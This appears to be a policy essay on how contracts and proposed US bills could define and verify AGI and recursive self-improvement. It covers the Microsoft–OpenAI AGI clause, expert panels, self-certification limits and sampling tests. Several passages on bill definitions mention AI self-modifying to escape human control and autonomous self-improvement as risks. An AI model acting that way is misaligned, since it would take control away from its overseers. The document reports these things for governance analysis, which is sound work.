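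| Experts verify | Only if they publish their reasons | Less easily, through the choice of experts and tasks | Probably months late | Before the verdict, but hardly after it |
| The company earns a set profit | Yes, in audited accounts | Yes, by moving costs between years | Probably years late | Yes, and courts are used to such disputes |
| Research stays faster for a set period | Not without access to the laboratory | Yes, by choosing a convenient baseline | Late by at least that period | Yes, over what caused the speed-up |
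| A date arrives | Yes | No | Only by luck | Hardly |

A late declaration matters more for safety rules than for revenue shares. If a revenue share ends a year late, one company has overpaid another, but a safety rule that takes effect a year late may be useless. A government therefore has reason to accept some false alarms in exchange for an early warning.

### Why contracts use dates and caps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what happens in every situation that matters. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the modern theory in 1986, and Hart developed it further with John Moore. A central idea is that two companies can both observe something but be unable to verify it, meaning prove it to a court. After months of using an OpenAI system, Microsoft's engineers might be sure that it could not do most jobs, but convincing a judge would be much harder.

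Suppose a declaration would save OpenAI $20 billion, a lawsuit would cost it $100 million, and courts wrongly uphold 30% of false declarations. A false declaration would then save OpenAI $6 billion on average, before legal costs. It would become unprofitable if courts upheld less than 0.5% of false declarations, or if OpenAI had to pay a penalty of more than about $8.4 billion whenever it lost.

When companies cannot write a trigger that a court could verify, they can agree instead on who decides. The 2019 agreement left the decision to OpenAI's board. Economists call the drawback hold-up. The company with the right to decide can demand better terms in return for not using that right, and its partner, expecting this, invests less. Suppose a $10 billion data centre would earn Microsoft $13 billion with OpenAI's models and nothing without them. It is worth building if the chance of losing the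 models is 20%, but not if it is 25%.

A court can check a date against a calendar and a cap against audited accounts. A cap also does some of what an AGI clause was supposed to do. OpenAI would take almost four years to reach the reported $38 billion cap with revenue of $50 billion a year, but only about 15 months if AGI tripled that revenue, and nobody would have to decide whether AGI was the cause.

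Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who both know the facts can sometimes design a contract that makes lying about them expensive. Under such a contract, Microsoft could challenge OpenAI's declaration of AGI, and whichever company turned out to be wrong would pay a large penalty. This works only if both companies privately agree on whether AGI has been reached. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella made clear on a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

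### What an expert panel would need

Critics quickly attacked the expert panel in the October 2025 agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complained that the panel had no published members, criteria or standards, which left the decision with the companies that had most at stake. It also noted that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist planned to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" at that point. Setting the standard after building the system would let OpenAI choose one that the system already meets.

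The missing criteria are a more serious fault than the missing names. Companies rarely appoint arbitrators years before a dispute, because the people they choose may retire or go to work for one side. The full contract may also contain criteria that the companies kept private. The panel was still an improvement because, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* points out, OpenAI could previously declare AGI alone. TechRadar goes too far in suggesting that the deal helped to make AGI a formal technical milestone, because without a published definition outsiders could not tell what the milestone was.

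*Panel Members* lists the names and backgrounds of all 40 members of the United Nations scientific panel on AI. That panel advises governments and does not settle contracts, so it needs public trust more than a commercial panel would. Before governments set it up, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended a council of 40 member states alongside an expert committee, to combine political legitimacy with scientific rigour. A commercial panel could divide responsibility similarly, with the companies deciding in the contract which kinds of work count and the experts judging only how well the system does that work.

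Choosing the experts is difficult because many of the best-qualified have worked for an AI developer or own shares in one. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one member and those two pick a third. Proposed laws would give developers more influence. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Cybersecurity Dive reports that another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require large developers to retain a government-licensed auditing organisation. Licensing would at least let the government remove a bad auditor.

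The panel would also need the exact unreleased system named in the declaration, with the same tools and computing budget, and tasks the developer had never seen. A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, shows why unseen tasks matter. Epoch AI built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI and, as Fortune (2025) reported, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had withheld some problems to check OpenAI's results independently.

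Agreeing on a standard of proof may take longest. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the evaluations and audits in a blueprint for federal AI rules rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A panel with 90 days to reach a verdict could not invent them, so the contract would have to include the method.

Even with a deadline, Microsoft would have a reason to delay. To address this, OpenAI could keep making its payments during the review, but into an account that neither company controls. The winner would receive the balance with interest. If the payments were $10 billion a year, the account would hold about $2.5 billion after 90 days.

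The contract should also limit repeat attempts. If a panel approves 5% of systems that fall short, and OpenAI submits such a system every three months for two years, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 34%. A one-year wait after each failure would reduce that chance to about 10%. On appeal, a second panel could repeat the test with new tasks chosen in the same way, which would be faster than asking a court to study the first panel's reasoning.

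### Can anyone certify AGI?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that an AI system cannot certify its own generality. The paper defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring them, and a budget of resources such as computing power. A system must meet nine conditions, including competence across the tasks, the ability to transfer what it learns, and accurate estimates of its own chances of success.

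The main theorem is that no computer program can correctly decide for every AI system, given its code, whether that system is AGI. It follows that no AI system can contain a method of self-certification that would work for every system. The proof uses Rice's theorem (1953), which says roughly that no program can decide for all programs whether their behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

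The theorem concerns a perfect test that works on every possible system, so it allows a test that is right 95% of the time or one that gives no answer in difficult cases. The proof also has a gap, because Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems must stay within a budget, and the paper does not show that Rice's theorem still applies to them. If there were 1,000 tasks, each with a time limit, a judge could run the system on all of them.

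The theorem applies equally to any program that an outside judge might use, so it is also no special argument against self-certification. The better reason to distrust a developer or its model as judge is that it has an interest in the answer. Majumdar also concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it depends on a system certifying itself as AGI. But a laboratory can improve its models without certifying any of them, because it only has to test whether each new model does better than the last.

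Majumdar's results are more useful for drafting a contract, because they show that "AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the mix of tasks. Suppose desk work accounts for 60% of wages and physical work for 40%. A system that beats people at 70% of desk work and no physical work beats them at 42% of all work. It meets the 2019 definition only if physical work doesn't count.

Majumdar argues that outside judges cannot settle the question from any finite sample of tasks either, but this result assumes that nobody has fixed the mix of tasks. Once the parties have fixed it, a panel can take a sample and accept a known rate of error, as drug regulators and auditors do.

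For example, the panel could draw 1,000 tasks at random, weighted by the wages people earn for doing them. Judges would compare the system's results with a skilled worker's without knowing which were which. If the system had to win at least 527 comparisons to pass, one that was really better at only half of the work would pass about 5% of the time, and one that was better at 55% of it would pass about 93% of the time.

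Borderline cases would remain uncertain. A system that was better at 51% of the work would meet the definition but fail this test about 85% of the time. The parties could accept this if they agreed on the error rates beforehand. Paying people $600 a day for two days' work on each task would cost $1.2 million, which is not a serious obstacle. Long projects are a bigger problem, because a panel with 90 days cannot watch a system manage the construction of a hospital.

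### Would self-improvement make a better trigger?

Recursive self-improvement has a clear advantage over AGI as a trigger because it concerns a single kind of work, so nobody has to decide how much of the economy's work a system must be able to do. But it is harder for outsiders to observe. A panel can test for AGI with a copy of the finished model, whereas testing for self-improvement requires many months of records on a developer's experiments, staff and chip use.

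A measurable version could set thresholds for the overall pace of progress and for the two measurements proposed earlier, of how much a new model helps and how much harder research becomes:

1. Over 12 months, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on hidden tests falls at least ninefold, compared with threefold in an ordinary year. That is twice the usual pace.
2. Randomly chosen teams using the newest model make progress at least 25% faster than similar teams using the previous one, with the same share of chips.
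3. For three models in a row, that gain is larger than the increase in work needed for the next improvement of the same size.

Gains of this size would be hard to measure. Teams vary a lot in how much they achieve in a month. If the typical variation were 40% of the average, a laboratory would need about 250 teams to distinguish a gap of ten percentage points from chance. Teams also share discoveries, so those with the older model would benefit from the newer one, and the gain would look smaller than it was.

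Developers could also manipulate the test. One that wanted to avoid the trigger could split a large update into five small ones that each made research 5% faster. Together they would make research 28% faster, but none would meet the second condition. The rule should therefore compare models a fixed number of months apart. A developer that wanted to meet the trigger could give the comparison teams less help or choose an unusually slow year as the baseline.

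An outside auditor with permanent access could catch some of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The task force could ask those auditors to collect the data.

The verdict would still come late. If a new model arrived every four months, testing three of them would take a year, and a laboratory working at twice the old pace would make two years' progress in that time. A safety rule could take effect in stages, requiring extra reporting after the first result and limiting research only after all three. A contract with $20 billion at stake can't be split up so easily, so a fixed date is still the better choice for it.

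### Definitions in bills and forecasts

American bills tend to define AGI broadly. A Senate bill from July 2025, S. 2604, defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50's summary. The bill would only have set up a Pentagon committee to study AGI, so the loose wording did little harm. A defence bill later that year also called for a committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". DefenseScoop (2025) used IBM's description to explain the term.

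Precision matters much more in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is closer to most definitions of AGI than to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Since "a broad range" of tasks need not be most tasks, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualify.

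Another Senate bill, S. 2938, includes the potential for self-modification to escape human control in its definition of superintelligence, according to a summary on Congress Docket. But it defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which a court could check almost as easily as a date. That threshold will go out of date, though. If efficiency triples every year, developers will be able to match such a system after two years with a ninth of the calculations, well below the threshold.

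Forecasting questions have to be precise because someone must settle them. A long-running question about AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on exam and programming questions. Outsiders can check all of this, but a system that ran most of the world's offices would fail if it couldn't assemble the model car. A market on whether a company will announce AGI is easier to settle, but it would need a rule for whether remarks like Greg Brockman's "I think we're there" count.

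Congress has also considered several ways to define self-improvement. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give an antitrust exemption to companies that jointly delay AI to reduce certain risks, if they notify the government first. One of those risks is AI that could "autonomously improve, or substantially facilitate the autonomous improvement of" AI in a way that creates a reasonable risk of harms such as new weapons or loss of control. A good coding assistant might "substantially facilitate" improvement, so a dispute would probably be about what counts as a reasonable risk. Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove they acted in good faith.

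The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would require developers that let the government test their models before release to disclose, on request, how much AI had contributed to building them, including an estimate of the work done without human review. It sets no threshold. The sponsors say in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the government has no reliable way to track how fast these capabilities are growing inside laboratories. The bill would help, but it would cover only developers that sign a testing agreement. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that developers disclose AI's role in building new models.

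Representative Ro Khanna plans to go further and ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Khanna had released only a summary when the article was published, so it was unclear how the bill would define recursive improvement. If the definition excluded laboratories where people still approved each experiment, the ban might not apply to anyone.

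Lawmakers can avoid some of these arguments by regulating the resources used for self-improvement. A California bill introduced on December 7 would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to it, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Auditors can count chips, but they would still have to decide which work on those chips is self-improvement. A laboratory could describe an experiment as product development even if its main purpose was to train an AI system to be a better AI researcher.

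The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what developers put into building models. The bill would also place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see the records needed to test for self-improvement. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, a laboratory working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in three years.
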